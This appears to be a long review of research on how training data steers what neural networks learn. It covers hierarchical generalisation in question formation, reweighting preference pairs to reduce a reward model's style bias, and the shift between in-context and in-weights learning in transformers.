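Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the questions the same and compared two types of statements for the network to copy. In a right-branching sentence, any extra clause comes after the main verb, like "that don't run" in the first example. In a centre-embedded sentence, the extra clause separates the subject from its verb, like "that doesn't bark" in the second. Copying doesn't involve moving an auxiliary, so a centre-embedded statement in this half of the data contradicts neither question rule.

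Such statements can still influence the choice, because the network learns to predict every word of the sequence, including the statement itself. After "The dog that the cats don't like", for example, the next auxiliary has to be *does*, to agree with "dog" rather than the nearer "cats". To predict it, the network has to keep track of the main subject across the clause, which probably also helps it find the main auxiliary when it forms a question. In a right-branching sentence, the main auxiliary directly follows the subject noun, so the neighbouring words are enough to predict it. This explanation would fit Ahuja and colleagues' finding that networks often failed to learn the hierarchical rule under training objectives such as sequence-to-sequence modelling, where they learn only to produce the output.

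Each of Qin and colleagues' data sets had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to copy. To vary the proportions of the two types, they generated new statements by putting different words into the sentence structures of the original data. They trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each mixture and tested them on questions where the first auxiliary is not the main one. A network that always moves the main auxiliary scores 100%, and one that always moves the first scores 0%.

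| Statements to copy | Result on the test questions |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | reliably the hierarchical rule |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | the hierarchical rule much less often |
| More even mixtures | differs between seeds, with many unstable runs |
| 1% centre-embedded, 99% right-branching | reliably the linear rule, with scores of 0% |
| All right-branching | neither rule, with scores of about 25% |

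A score of 25% is what one would expect from guessing among *do*, *does*, *don't* and *doesn't*.

The results change abruptly at both ends of the table. Replacing only 500 centre-embedded statements, or one per cent, with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely. This is surprising because all 50,000 questions are built on right-branching statements, so every network was trained on plenty of that type anyway.

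The researchers also divided the centre-embedded statements by the main subject's role in the extra clause. The keys are the subject of that clause in "the keys that unlock the cabinet" and the object in "the keys that the bear uses". Both kinds led networks to the hierarchical rule about equally well.

An earlier workshop version, *Sometimes I Am a Tree: Data Drives Fragile Hierarchical Generalization*, focused on question formation. The November 2025 conference version, *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, also covers a second task, in which the network changes a sentence from the past to the present tense and has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun before it, and the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject.

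In this task, networks applied the hierarchical rule to centre-embedded sentences whatever the mixture. The mixture affected only how they treated right-branching sentences, where some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and some remained unstable. A network can therefore follow different rules for different types of sentence, which a single test score may not reveal. Statements like "the keys that unlock the cabinet" also had a stronger effect here than the other kind, perhaps because both of their verbs agree with the main subject.

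### Why a mixture leaves the outcome to chance

On the original data, which contain both types of statement, networks with different seeds had similar training losses and similar accuracy on new questions of the kind seen in training. When the training loss levelled off, all of them scored 0% on the test questions, so they had all learned the linear rule first. Many later moved towards the hierarchical rule, but at different times and often only temporarily. In some runs the test score swung widely until the end of training, even after the researchers had lowered the learning rate.

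Qin and colleagues measured this instability with the total variation of the test score, which is based on the sum of its rises and falls during a run. A score that keeps going up and down has a higher total variation than one that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there. Mixing the two types of statement made more runs unstable. The final scores of stable runs clustered near 0% and 100%, while unstable runs tended to end in between. As in the parenthesis task, averaging over all the seeds would hide this pattern.

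The researchers attribute the instability to competition between the two parts of the data. Both rules answer every training question correctly, so the questions don't penalise a network for switching between them. Only the copied statements favour one rule over the other, and only indirectly. Small differences in the starting weights or example order don't matter much when nearly all the statements favour the same rule. But when some favour each rule, neither has a large advantage, and those differences can decide which rule a network ends up with, or whether it settles on one at all. They also report that without competing data, a network learns one rule directly, without a late switch.

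Ahuja and colleagues had instead used a Bayesian analysis to argue that transformers prefer the hierarchical rule because it is a simpler account of the data. Qin and colleagues object that this explains neither why networks learn the linear rule first nor why different seeds end with different rules. Their objection counts against using a posterior preference for one solution to predict a single run. It doesn't refute the claim about simplicity, because such a preference doesn't determine the order in which gradient descent finds solutions.

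### The number of sentence structures

A data set with only right-branching statements produced neither rule, although it should have produced the linear rule most reliably if purity alone determined the outcome. The data also needs variety, which Qin and colleagues measured by counting the different syntax trees in it. A syntax tree is a diagram of how words group into phrases and clauses. Two sentences with different words can share a tree, as "The dog chased a cat" and "My aunt bought the house" do.

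They first used only centre-embedded statements and varied the number of distinct syntax trees among them, again with 50 seeds per data set. They counted a network as committed to a rule if its test score was above 95% or below 5%.

With fewer than five trees, training was stable but the networks did not consistently follow one rule. Networks trained on a single tree used the hierarchical rule for test sentences with that tree or a similar one, but answered at random on very different ones. They had memorised how to treat particular structures. With 5 to 20 trees, memorising no longer worked well, but the networks did not reliably learn a general rule, and their scores fluctuated. With at least 50 trees, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

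Right-branching statements have too little structural variety for the same experiment, so the researchers took the mixture with 99% right-branching statements and changed how varied the trees were in the centre-embedded 1%. The same three stages appeared, except that with enough variety the networks settled on the linear rule. A small number of varied centre-embedded statements helped the networks learn the linear rule, which such statements normally discourage. This may be because variety makes memorisation harder and pushes the network towards a general rule, while the more common type of statement determines which one.

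A pure data set removes the competition between rules, but a network learns a general rule from it only if the sentences are varied enough. With mixed data, which rule the network learns can still depend on chance, even when the sentences have many different structures.

### Behaviour and attention

Qin and colleagues measured test scores and how they changed during training, but did not identify the computation behind either rule. Li and colleagues, whose work on parentheses compared attention patterns with behaviour, looked for such a computation in this task too. They examined 79 transformers trained by Qin and colleagues' procedure, each with six layers and about 19 million weights. The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, and all of them correctly answered every question of the kind used in training.

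The team looked for attention heads in the first three layers that attend to the main auxiliary just before the network begins the question. A head counted if it gave that word more than 20% of its attention in at least 80% of the examples, and 59 of the 79 networks had one. The published precision (0.76) and recall (0.85) imply that about 45 of these 59 networks favoured the hierarchical rule on the test questions, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head. The head is a useful but imperfect sign of which rule a network follows.

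It does not seem to be the mechanism, however. When Li and colleagues made these heads attend equally to all the words available to them, or replaced their attention with its average pattern, the mean test score changed by less than one percentage point. The heads' function is also unclear, because Li and colleagues identified them using sentences of the training kind, where the main auxiliary is also the first one. A head that attends to the first auxiliary would also qualify. Like the parenthesis retraining, Qin and colleagues' experiments are therefore strong evidence of control over behaviour, but not over the internal computation.

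### Choosing data by linguistic reasoning

Researchers chose these sentences by asking which ones make it necessary to track the main clause, which didn't require measuring a susceptibility. Linguists had debated related questions for decades. David Lightfoot, for instance, argued in 1989 that children can learn a particular rule from simple examples if they hear rich enough sentences elsewhere. Qin and colleagues see support for this view in their results, since their networks learned to form questions correctly from simple questions and more complex statements.

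This approach controlled the outcome more completely than patterning did in the parenthesis task. Choosing suitable statements reliably produced either rule, whereas altering the parenthesis data reliably produced only counting. The comparison is uneven, because Qin and colleagues could change half of the training data and the tasks may differ in difficulty. Their method also depends on a theory of the task. A researcher who didn't know that sentences have main and embedded clauses would have had no reason to sort the statements this way.

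Susceptibilities might help in such a case, and question formation would be a good test. One could apply the parenthesis procedure to the copied statements and see whether the centre-embedded ones stand out without anyone labelling them.

But the results also suggest that the susceptibilities would depend heavily on the mixture at which researchers measured them, because the same kind of sentence can push networks in opposite directions depending on what else is in the data. Adding 1% of varied centre-embedded statements to purely right-branching data lowers the test score from about 25% to 0%. When few right-branching statements remain, replacing them with centre-embedded ones raises the score sharply.

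It is less clear how well sentence selection works outside artificial languages. The training data in these experiments had a vocabulary of only 71 tokens, and Yang and colleagues note that most positive results on question formation depend on synthetic data.

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, selected sentences from Wikipedia instead. They trained language models on 50 million tokens of text and tested whether the models made a verb agree with its subject when another noun came between them. From one version of the text, they removed all sentences with a noun phrase between subject and verb, and sentences with deeply embedded clauses. In the other version, half the sentences came from a set rich in such constructions. They then trained all the models further on English text without these constructions.

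When both stages used English, the models that had seen the extra constructions chose the right verb 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the others and 50% for guessing. When the first stage used German, Russian or Japanese, the gain was between 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The selection had some effect on natural text, but far less than in the artificial task. One reason may be that many of the selected sentences fit both rules. The researchers counted any noun phrase between subject and verb, even one with the same number as the subject, and both rules then give the same verb.

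## Removing style bias from a reward model by reweighting preference pairs

The networks in the parenthesis and grammar experiments were small and learned from artificial data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried patterning on a practical problem, stopping a reward model from favouring long and heavily formatted answers. The reward model had 9 billion weights, about 3,000 times as many as the language model in the induction experiment.

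### Reward models and style bias

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use it in place of human judgement when they train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or when they pick the best of several candidate answers. Its training data are preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, a chosen response y⁺ that someone judged to be better, and a rejected response y⁻. If r is the reward, the loss on a pair is

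$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2.

In open collections of preference pairs, the longer response is chosen 56% to 63% of the time. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. Length alone predicts these preferences poorly, but it adds some accuracy to a model that also uses content. The problem is therefore how much the model relies on each cue. In the parenthesis task, by contrast, the unwanted rule fitted the training data perfectly, and the problem was which of two complete rules the model followed.

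In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but it still scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

Their benchmark, also called RM-Bench, has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt comes with a correct and an incorrect response, both written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three splits:

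| Split | Style of the two responses |
|---|---|
| Easy | the correct response is longer or more formatted |
| Normal | both have the same style |
| Hard | the incorrect response is longer or more formatted |

Guessing gives 50% on each split. A model that judged only by style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, while one that ignored style would score about the same on all three. In 2024, the reward model with the best average among nearly 40 scored 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard. The bias also seems to carry over to language models trained with such reward models. In a comparison of four reward models, those with higher Hard accuracy on chat produced language models that depended less on style, although four is a small sample.

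### From benchmark losses to training weights

Wang and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model, on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2. They used 74,508 of its 77,012 pairs. In the other 2,504, their software had cut off the text before the end of the prompt, which made the two responses identical. The loss on two identical responses is 0.69 whatever the model's weights are, so these pairs all had exactly the same susceptibilities, which made them stand out.

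The simpler version of the experiment used the average losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits as observables. The researchers used 400 SGLD samples near the trained model to estimate a susceptibility matrix with three rows and 74,508 columns.

The target was (2, −1, −2), which means raising the Easy loss and lowering the Normal and Hard losses. A model that relies on style does well on Easy partly for the wrong reason, so it should lose some accuracy there when it stops. As before, each pair's multiplier is ρ = 1 + αs, where s is the pair's score from the patterning equation and α, here 250, sets the size of the change. If the three rows of the matrix were orthogonal and had equal lengths, the score would be proportional to 2χ(Easy) − χ(Normal) − 2χ(Hard), where χ is the pair's susceptibility for each loss.

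OffsetBias, one source in the Skywork data, is a set of pairs that other researchers built to counter style bias. For the chat comparisons, its average susceptibilities are about 0.026, −0.015 and −0.074, so the simplified score is 0.215. In Magpie Ultra, another source, a language model without instruction training wrote the rejected responses, and some are garbled. Its averages are −0.012, −0.004 and −0.005, for a score of −0.010. Extra weight on Magpie Ultra would lower all three losses, but the Easy loss most, which is the opposite of the target. The method can therefore reduce the weight of data that generally make the reward model better.

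About 5.3% of the pairs got a negative multiplier. For these, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the multiplier without its minus sign. The swap pushes the model in the same direction as the negative multiplier, but with a different force. If f is the reward of the originally chosen response minus that of the other, the two gradients are related by

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{swapped}} = -e^{f}\, \nabla \ell$$

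Swapping the pair produces a gradient about 7.4 times as large as a negative multiplier would when f is 2, but only 0.14 times as large when f is −2. The swap therefore has the strongest effect on pairs where the model confidently agrees with the original label. The researchers call the swap a heuristic and say they are still looking for a more principled treatment.

Finally, they trained new reward models from Gemma 2 9B Instruct on the reweighted pairs, with five seeds for each target.

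### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Besides RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues used *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has new prompts written by people. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. In all but one of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the best of four responses (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026).

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
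|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Target (2, −1, −2), α = 250 | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Target (4, −1, −2), α = 100 | 80.8% | 69.8% | 51.5% | 67.4% | 77.2% |
| Target with fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model's choices depended much less on style. But Normal accuracy, which is measured on pairs of responses in the same style, fell slightly, so the model did not get better at judging content.

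The weaker intervention (α = 100) may be a better choice in practice because it raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points with no detectable drop on RewardBench 2.

The results differ greatly between domains. On chat, the main target left the Easy and Hard scores almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%. On code, it changed almost nothing, and Hard accuracy stayed at 29%. Overall accuracy weights the four domains equally, so chat accounts for 9 of the 14.2 points gained on Hard, although it has only 129 of the 1,327 prompts.

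The bias reversed on RM-Bench's safety prompts. Some of these are harmful requests that a model should refuse, and others are harmless but look alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. For the harmless prompts, the correct response answers the question and the incorrect one refuses. On these prompts, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% while Hard accuracy rose from 74.9% to 89.1%, so the model now did better when the correct response was in the plainer style.

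### Tracing the side effect to 2,112 pairs

An answer is usually longer than a refusal, so training that favours shorter responses may also favour refusals. Wang and colleagues therefore searched for phrases such as "I cannot help" and found 3,466 training pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal. The average multiplier of these pairs was 0.51, compared with 0.97 for all pairs and 0.96 for pairs in which only the chosen response was a refusal. The reweighting had therefore weakened the reward model's training to penalise wrong refusals, but not its training to prefer correct ones.

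The effect depended on length:

| Length of the chosen response | Pairs | Average multiplier | Share with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than twice the refusal | 2,112 | 0.27 | 27.3% |
| One to two times the refusal | 587 | 0.67 | 19.8% |
| No longer than the refusal | 767 | 1.07 | 2.6% |

In more than a quarter of the 2,112 pairs, the altered data trained the model to prefer the refusal. Nearly all of these pairs came from WildGuard, a safety data set, and the prompts were harmless requests with suspicious wording, much like those in the benchmark.

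Pairs with a similar difference in length but no rejected refusal had an average multiplier of 0.56, so length alone accounts for about 60% of the drop from 0.97 to 0.27. The rest is specific to refusals.

To test the diagnosis, the researchers set the multipliers of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained the model with five seeds. Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and Normal accuracy by 4.5 instead of 16.8, so less than 3% of the training pairs had caused about 70% of the fall. The intervention worked just as well without reweighting them. Hard accuracy across the benchmark still rose by 14.6 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was unchanged.

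This is the most convincing evidence in the paper that the weights are useful for understanding what an intervention does. A method that edits the model would not have pointed to particular training examples. However, the researchers found the problem through the benchmark, guessed which pairs might be responsible, and only then used the weights to check.

The side effect also followed from the target. The average Easy loss can rise through a moderate rise in every domain or a huge rise in one, and the three observables cannot distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with fifteen observables, the Easy, Normal and Hard losses for each of chat, code, mathematics, harmful prompts and harmless prompts. The new target was to raise the Easy loss in every domain, lower the Hard loss by the same amount, and keep the Normal loss fixed.

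With this target, Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points, and the 2,112 pairs no longer had unusual multipliers. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points overall, but RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, three times as much as before. The multipliers varied more, and 18.1% of the pairs had swapped labels, so the larger drop may come from reversing so many preferences. Simply resetting the 2,112 pairs gave a larger gain on Hard and a smaller loss on RewardBench 2, though it protected the harmless prompts less well.

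### Would reweighting by length do the same?

Differences in response length leave most of the variation in the multipliers unexplained, so length alone could not replace susceptibilities in calculating them. In the main experiment, the multiplier had a correlation of −0.23 with the number of extra words in the chosen response, the strongest correlation with any surface feature. Lists and headings had weaker correlations, which nearly vanished among pairs of similar length. With fifteen observables, the correlation with length also nearly vanished.

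Wang and colleagues also trained a model with multipliers based on length alone. Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, so the model now favoured short and plain responses. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for patterning in the same set of single runs.

This control was much more drastic than patterning. Let z be the chosen response's extra length in standard deviations from the average. For pairs with z between −1 and 1, the multiplier was

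$$\rho_{\text{length}} = 0.966 - \frac{0.563}{0.228}\, z \approx 0.966 - 2.47\,z$$

where 0.563 is the standard deviation of patterning's multipliers and 0.228 is the size of the correlation. The other pairs kept a multiplier of 1. The multipliers in the formula therefore range from about 3.4 to −1.5. A line fitted to patterning's own multipliers would have a slope of only 0.563 × 0.228, or about 0.13, which is 19 times gentler. It isn't surprising that the control overshot.

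A weaker version of the control might perform almost as well as patterning. If all the control's effects shrank in proportion until its Hard gain matched patterning's 12.2 points in the same set of runs, Easy accuracy would fall by about 17 points and RewardBench 2 accuracy by 3.8, compared with 13.6 and 1.5 for patterning. Patterning would still be ahead, but by much less. However, there is no particular reason to expect the effects to shrink in proportion. The researchers acknowledge that they did not tune the control, so the comparison shows that patterning beats one crude use of length, but not that it would beat a well-chosen one.

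Another simple alternative would be to give extra weight to all the OffsetBias pairs, which are labeled by source and were designed to reduce style bias. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with this method or with ordinary influence functions, which other researchers have used to select preference pairs.

### Using the same weights for other models

The researchers next trained three other models with the multipliers calculated for Gemma 2 9B, without measuring new susceptibilities. The changes below are in percentage points.

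| Model | Hard, equal weights | Hard, three-loss weights | Change in Easy | Change in RewardBench 2 | Change in Hard, fifteen-loss weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% | 57.6% | −17.7 | −3.2 | +8.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | 56.6% | −14.0 | −1.4 | +10.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% | 57.9% | −16.0 | −2.2 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 49.4% | −2.1 | −0.6 | +1.9 |

The three-loss weights worked about as well for the other two Gemma models as for the one that produced them, so they must reflect something these models share, not just accidental features of one trained network. This makes it possible to compute the weights on a small model and use them to train a larger one, though the largest step tested was from 9 to 27 billion parameters.

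The weak result for Llama is harder to explain. Llama learned a similar bias from the same pairs, but the reweighting hardly reduced it, and the gain of 2.8 points has a standard error of 1.6. If the multipliers worked only by making short answers count for more, one would expect a larger effect. Perhaps different families of models pick up style from different pairs. The training settings also differed, and Llama's learning rate was five times that of Gemma 2 9B. Measuring susceptibilities on Llama itself would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

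### How far the measurements explain the result

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success. They also chose the target and α after seeing how several options scored on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so they describe RewardBench 2 as a validation set, not a held-out test.

The model could not have memorised the answers to individual benchmark prompts this way, because the benchmark affects the weights only through three or fifteen average losses. But the weights may favour training pairs that resemble RM-Bench's prompts or its particular way of rewriting responses in different styles. Transfer to other Gemma models doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on the same benchmark. A simple check would be to calculate the weights from half of the prompts and test on the other half. The RewardBench 2 results are some evidence that the models did not become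 much worse in general, but that benchmark doesn't specifically test style bias.

The intervention was also far too large for the linear approximation behind the patterning equation. The first-order prediction for the change in the losses is the target multiplied by αβ. Here β was 300/74,508, or about 0.004, so αβ was about 1 and the Hard loss should have fallen by about 2. A loss can't go below zero, so it would have had to start at about 2 or higher, yet it is only 0.69 when the model gives both responses the same reward. Wang and colleagues accept that the equation gave only the direction of the change, and treat the usefulness of that direction as an experimental finding.

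Even the relative sizes of the changes did not follow the fifteen-loss target. Code had the largest target, twice that of mathematics, but its Hard accuracy rose by only 2.1 points (standard error 2.2), compared with 22.7 for mathematics. This isn't a strict test, because the equation predicts changes in loss, while the researchers report accuracies for the retrained models.

The measurements also appear to contain errors. The multipliers should average 1 across all training pairs, but with fifteen observables they averaged 0.82. If their distribution had the same bell shape but were centered on 1, about 14% of the labels would be swapped instead of 18%. Because all five seeds used the same measured weights, the standard errors don't measure how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the sampling.

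### Cost and other ways to reduce the bias

Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Each new target then required retraining the reward model.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) reduced the same kind of bias without retraining the reward model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 500 answers with their plain-text versions and selected the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown. They then set these features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

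Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points. When Sun and colleagues selected the features for one of these models from RM-Bench's own responses, its Hard accuracy rose by 13.2 points. This version is the fairest comparison with patterning, because both used the benchmark to design the intervention.

| Method and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
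|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three losses, Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, fifteen losses, Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| SteerRM, separate examples, Llama 3.1 8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| SteerRM, benchmark examples, Llama 3.1 8B | −6.9 | −0.5 | +13.2 | +2.0 |

SteerRM achieved nearly the same gain on Hard as patterning with half the loss on Easy, and it needed far less computation because it reused sparse autoencoders that others had already trained. But these results come from different reward models, and neither team tried both methods on the same one. The comparison is somewhat closer on Gemma 2 2B, where the transferred patterning weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 17.7, while SteerRM raised Hard by 5.7 and lowered Easy by 4.3. Patterning has the practical advantage that the finished reward model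 needs no extra processing to score a response.

New data can improve a reward model much more than either method. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs and selected 26 million, about 350 times as many as Wang and colleagues used. People checked some of the labels using search engines and other tools, and language models used these examples to judge more pairs. A reward model trained from Llama 3.1 8B on the selected pairs scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. (A caption in *Patterning in Practice* mistakenly attributes the 86.5% to the original Skywork preference data.) Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the Hard score to 93.5%.

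The higher Normal score means this model was much better at recognising the correct answer, as well as less sensitive to style. Patterning reweighted existing pairs, which lowered accuracy on Easy, raised it on Hard, and added little on Normal. New pairs can also teach the model things that the existing pairs don't contain.

Good data do not guarantee a score near 90% on Hard. Another model in the series, trained from Qwen3 8B on the same 26 million pairs, scored only 70.1%. Direct copying from the benchmark is a less likely explanation for the high scores, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, and later made stricter checks. Human work was also essential. In an early test of the selection process, filtering by people improved the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone improved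 it by 0.1. Patterning might be useful where collecting more human judgements is too expensive, or as a further step after collecting them, but nobody has yet tried it on the larger data set.

### Whether an internal mechanism changed

In the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet measured how attention heads responded to data and then checked the heads of the retrained networks. Here the observables were losses on benchmark questions, and the check was accuracy on benchmark questions. The posterior averages of these losses do not identify which computation changed. They may still carry information about internal structure, as Wang and colleagues argue, because they depend on how the loss changes when the weights vary. With such observables, patterning is very close to a Bayesian influence function.

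At least two internal changes could explain the smaller gap between Easy and Hard. The retrained model might no longer use length and formatting to calculate the reward. Or it might still use them as before, with a new preference for short answers that partly cancels the old one. The reversed scores on the safety prompts fit the second explanation better, at least for those prompts. A model that ignored style would have scored about the same on all three splits, but the retrained model scored 52.2% on Easy and 89.1% on Hard.

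SteerRM gives more direct evidence about what the model computes internally. Sun and colleagues found most of the features that respond to formatting in the second, third and fourth of the model's 32 layers. Some respond to specific marks, such as the double asterisks for bold text, and switching them off changed which answers the model scored higher. Wang and colleagues could test for the same features in their retrained models. If the features had become weaker, or switching them off no longer affected the scores, this would suggest the model had stopped using formatting. If switching them off still had a large effect, the model would probably be offsetting the old bias with a new one, and the old bias could return on answers where the two don't cancel.

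## Learning from context or storing in weights

Most of the experiments so far examined networks at the end of training. But a network may learn one mechanism and later replace it with another, even if the training data never change. The clearest examples come from tasks that a transformer can solve either by reading the answer from its prompt or by recalling it from training.

### An image-label task with two solutions

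In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) built such a task from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class with a fixed number as its label. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the network must predict.

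In "bursty" sequences, the query's class appears three times among the eight examples. The network can find a matching image in the prompt and copy its label (in-context learning), or recall the label from earlier training (in-weights learning). A second class also appears three times, so choosing the most frequent label doesn't work. The remaining sequences contain randomly selected images, which seldom include the query's class, so the network usually has to recall the label.

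Because the labels never change during training, both strategies give the same answers on bursty sequences. Two kinds of test prompt distinguish them. The in-context test shows four examples each of two characters that were absent from training, and randomly assigns them the labels 0 and 1. Recalling trained labels doesn't help, and guessing between the two labels is right 50% of the time. The in-weights test uses familiar characters with their usual labels but includes no example of the query's class. Guessing among all 1,600 labels is right one time in 1,600.

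A larger share of bursty sequences made a 12-layer transformer better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. This is partly because more classes make each class rarer and so harder to memorise, but the network with 1,600 classes recalled far fewer labels even after the same number of exposures to each class. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many classes. It also improved when the drawings within a class varied more, which surprised the researchers because variation makes the task harder. Apparently the variation hinders recall more than it hinders matching.

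None of these networks did well on both tests, although language models can clearly do both. Chan and colleagues therefore made some classes much more common than others, using a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the class with rank x is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

With 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up 0.08% of the examples when α = 0, about 29% when α = 1, and about 94% when α = 2. At α = 1, the network recalled the common classes and still learned new ones from context. At higher values, it lost most of its in-context learning. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1, though the best value may depend on the training setup. The architecture matters too, since recurrent networks of the same size never learned from context on such data.

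*Contrast Matters* (2026) extends the idea of burstiness to real language tasks, where examples can be more or less similar to the query. It reports that the examples in a prompt also need to contrast with one another, or a model may copy labels indiscriminately.

### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended training to as many as 50 million. It used only bursty sequences, so in-context learning was enough to solve the training task. Accuracy on the in-context test rose but then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

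Changing the data could delay the decline but not prevent it. With more classes, in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. More images per class raised the peak at first but made the decline steeper. When Singh and colleagues held the total at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 images each were more favourable to in-context learning than 1,600 classes of 160. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak considerably, and with an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared. Deeper networks had no consistent advantage.

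The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. At moderate strengths, in-context learning did not decline for as long as the researchers trained, but the networks did little or no in-weights learning. Applying the penalty only to the MLPs or the image encoder also helped, while applying it only to the attention layers did not. Since earlier work suggests that MLPs store much of what a transformer memorises, the researchers took this as evidence that memorised information was displacing in-context learning. They ran two seeds per experiment and saw no qualitative difference between them.

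A network can abandon in-context learning even when it already gives the right answers. The researchers suspect this happens because attention never selects the matching example perfectly, which leaves a small loss that recall can reduce further.

### What replaces in-context learning

To find out what the networks learn instead, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). Each prompt contained only two image-label pairs, one of them from the query's class. The dataset had 12,800 classes with 20 images each.

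They used four tests. Suppose that characters X and Y had the labels 24 and 25 during training, and that the query is an X:

| Test | Labels in the prompt | Strategy that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | X and Y have the labels 0 and 1 | using the pairs in the prompt |
| In-weights | two other characters have their own labels | recalling 24 without help from the prompt |
| Mixed | two other characters, one of them with the label 24 | recognising 24 among the labels in the prompt |
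| Flip | X has the label 25 and Y has 24 | answering 25, as the prompt indicates |

A network that relies on what it learned in training answers 24 on the flip test and scores 0%, so this test shows which strategy dominates.

By the end of training, the network scored 98.7% on the mixed test, where guessing gives 50%. On the in-weights test, it chose the right label only 0.08% of the time even after a run 16 times as long, compared with about 0.008% for guessing. The network had therefore replaced in-context learning with a strategy that relies on both its weights and the prompt, using stored knowledge to judge which of the labels in the prompt belonged to the query. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted from in-context learning to the new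 strategy.

Both strategies use the same second layer, whose heads attend to the correct label and copy it into the output. During in-context learning, the two layers form an ordinary induction circuit, in which first-layer heads copy information about each image into the position of the label after it. Later, the first-layer heads at a label's position attend to the label itself instead of the image before it. The second layer then selects a label because it fits the query, regardless of which image it follows. The researchers think the first layer has learned to turn each label into something like a typical image of its class, but they could not verify this directly.

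The researchers tested what each layer contributed by swapping parts between checkpoints of the same run. Replacing an earlier checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training hardly changed its behaviour, except at the very beginning of training. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the rest of the network from later ones, the behaviour stayed as it had been at that checkpoint. The switch between strategies therefore happened in the first layer. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a test score, because they changed one part of the network and observed the effect.

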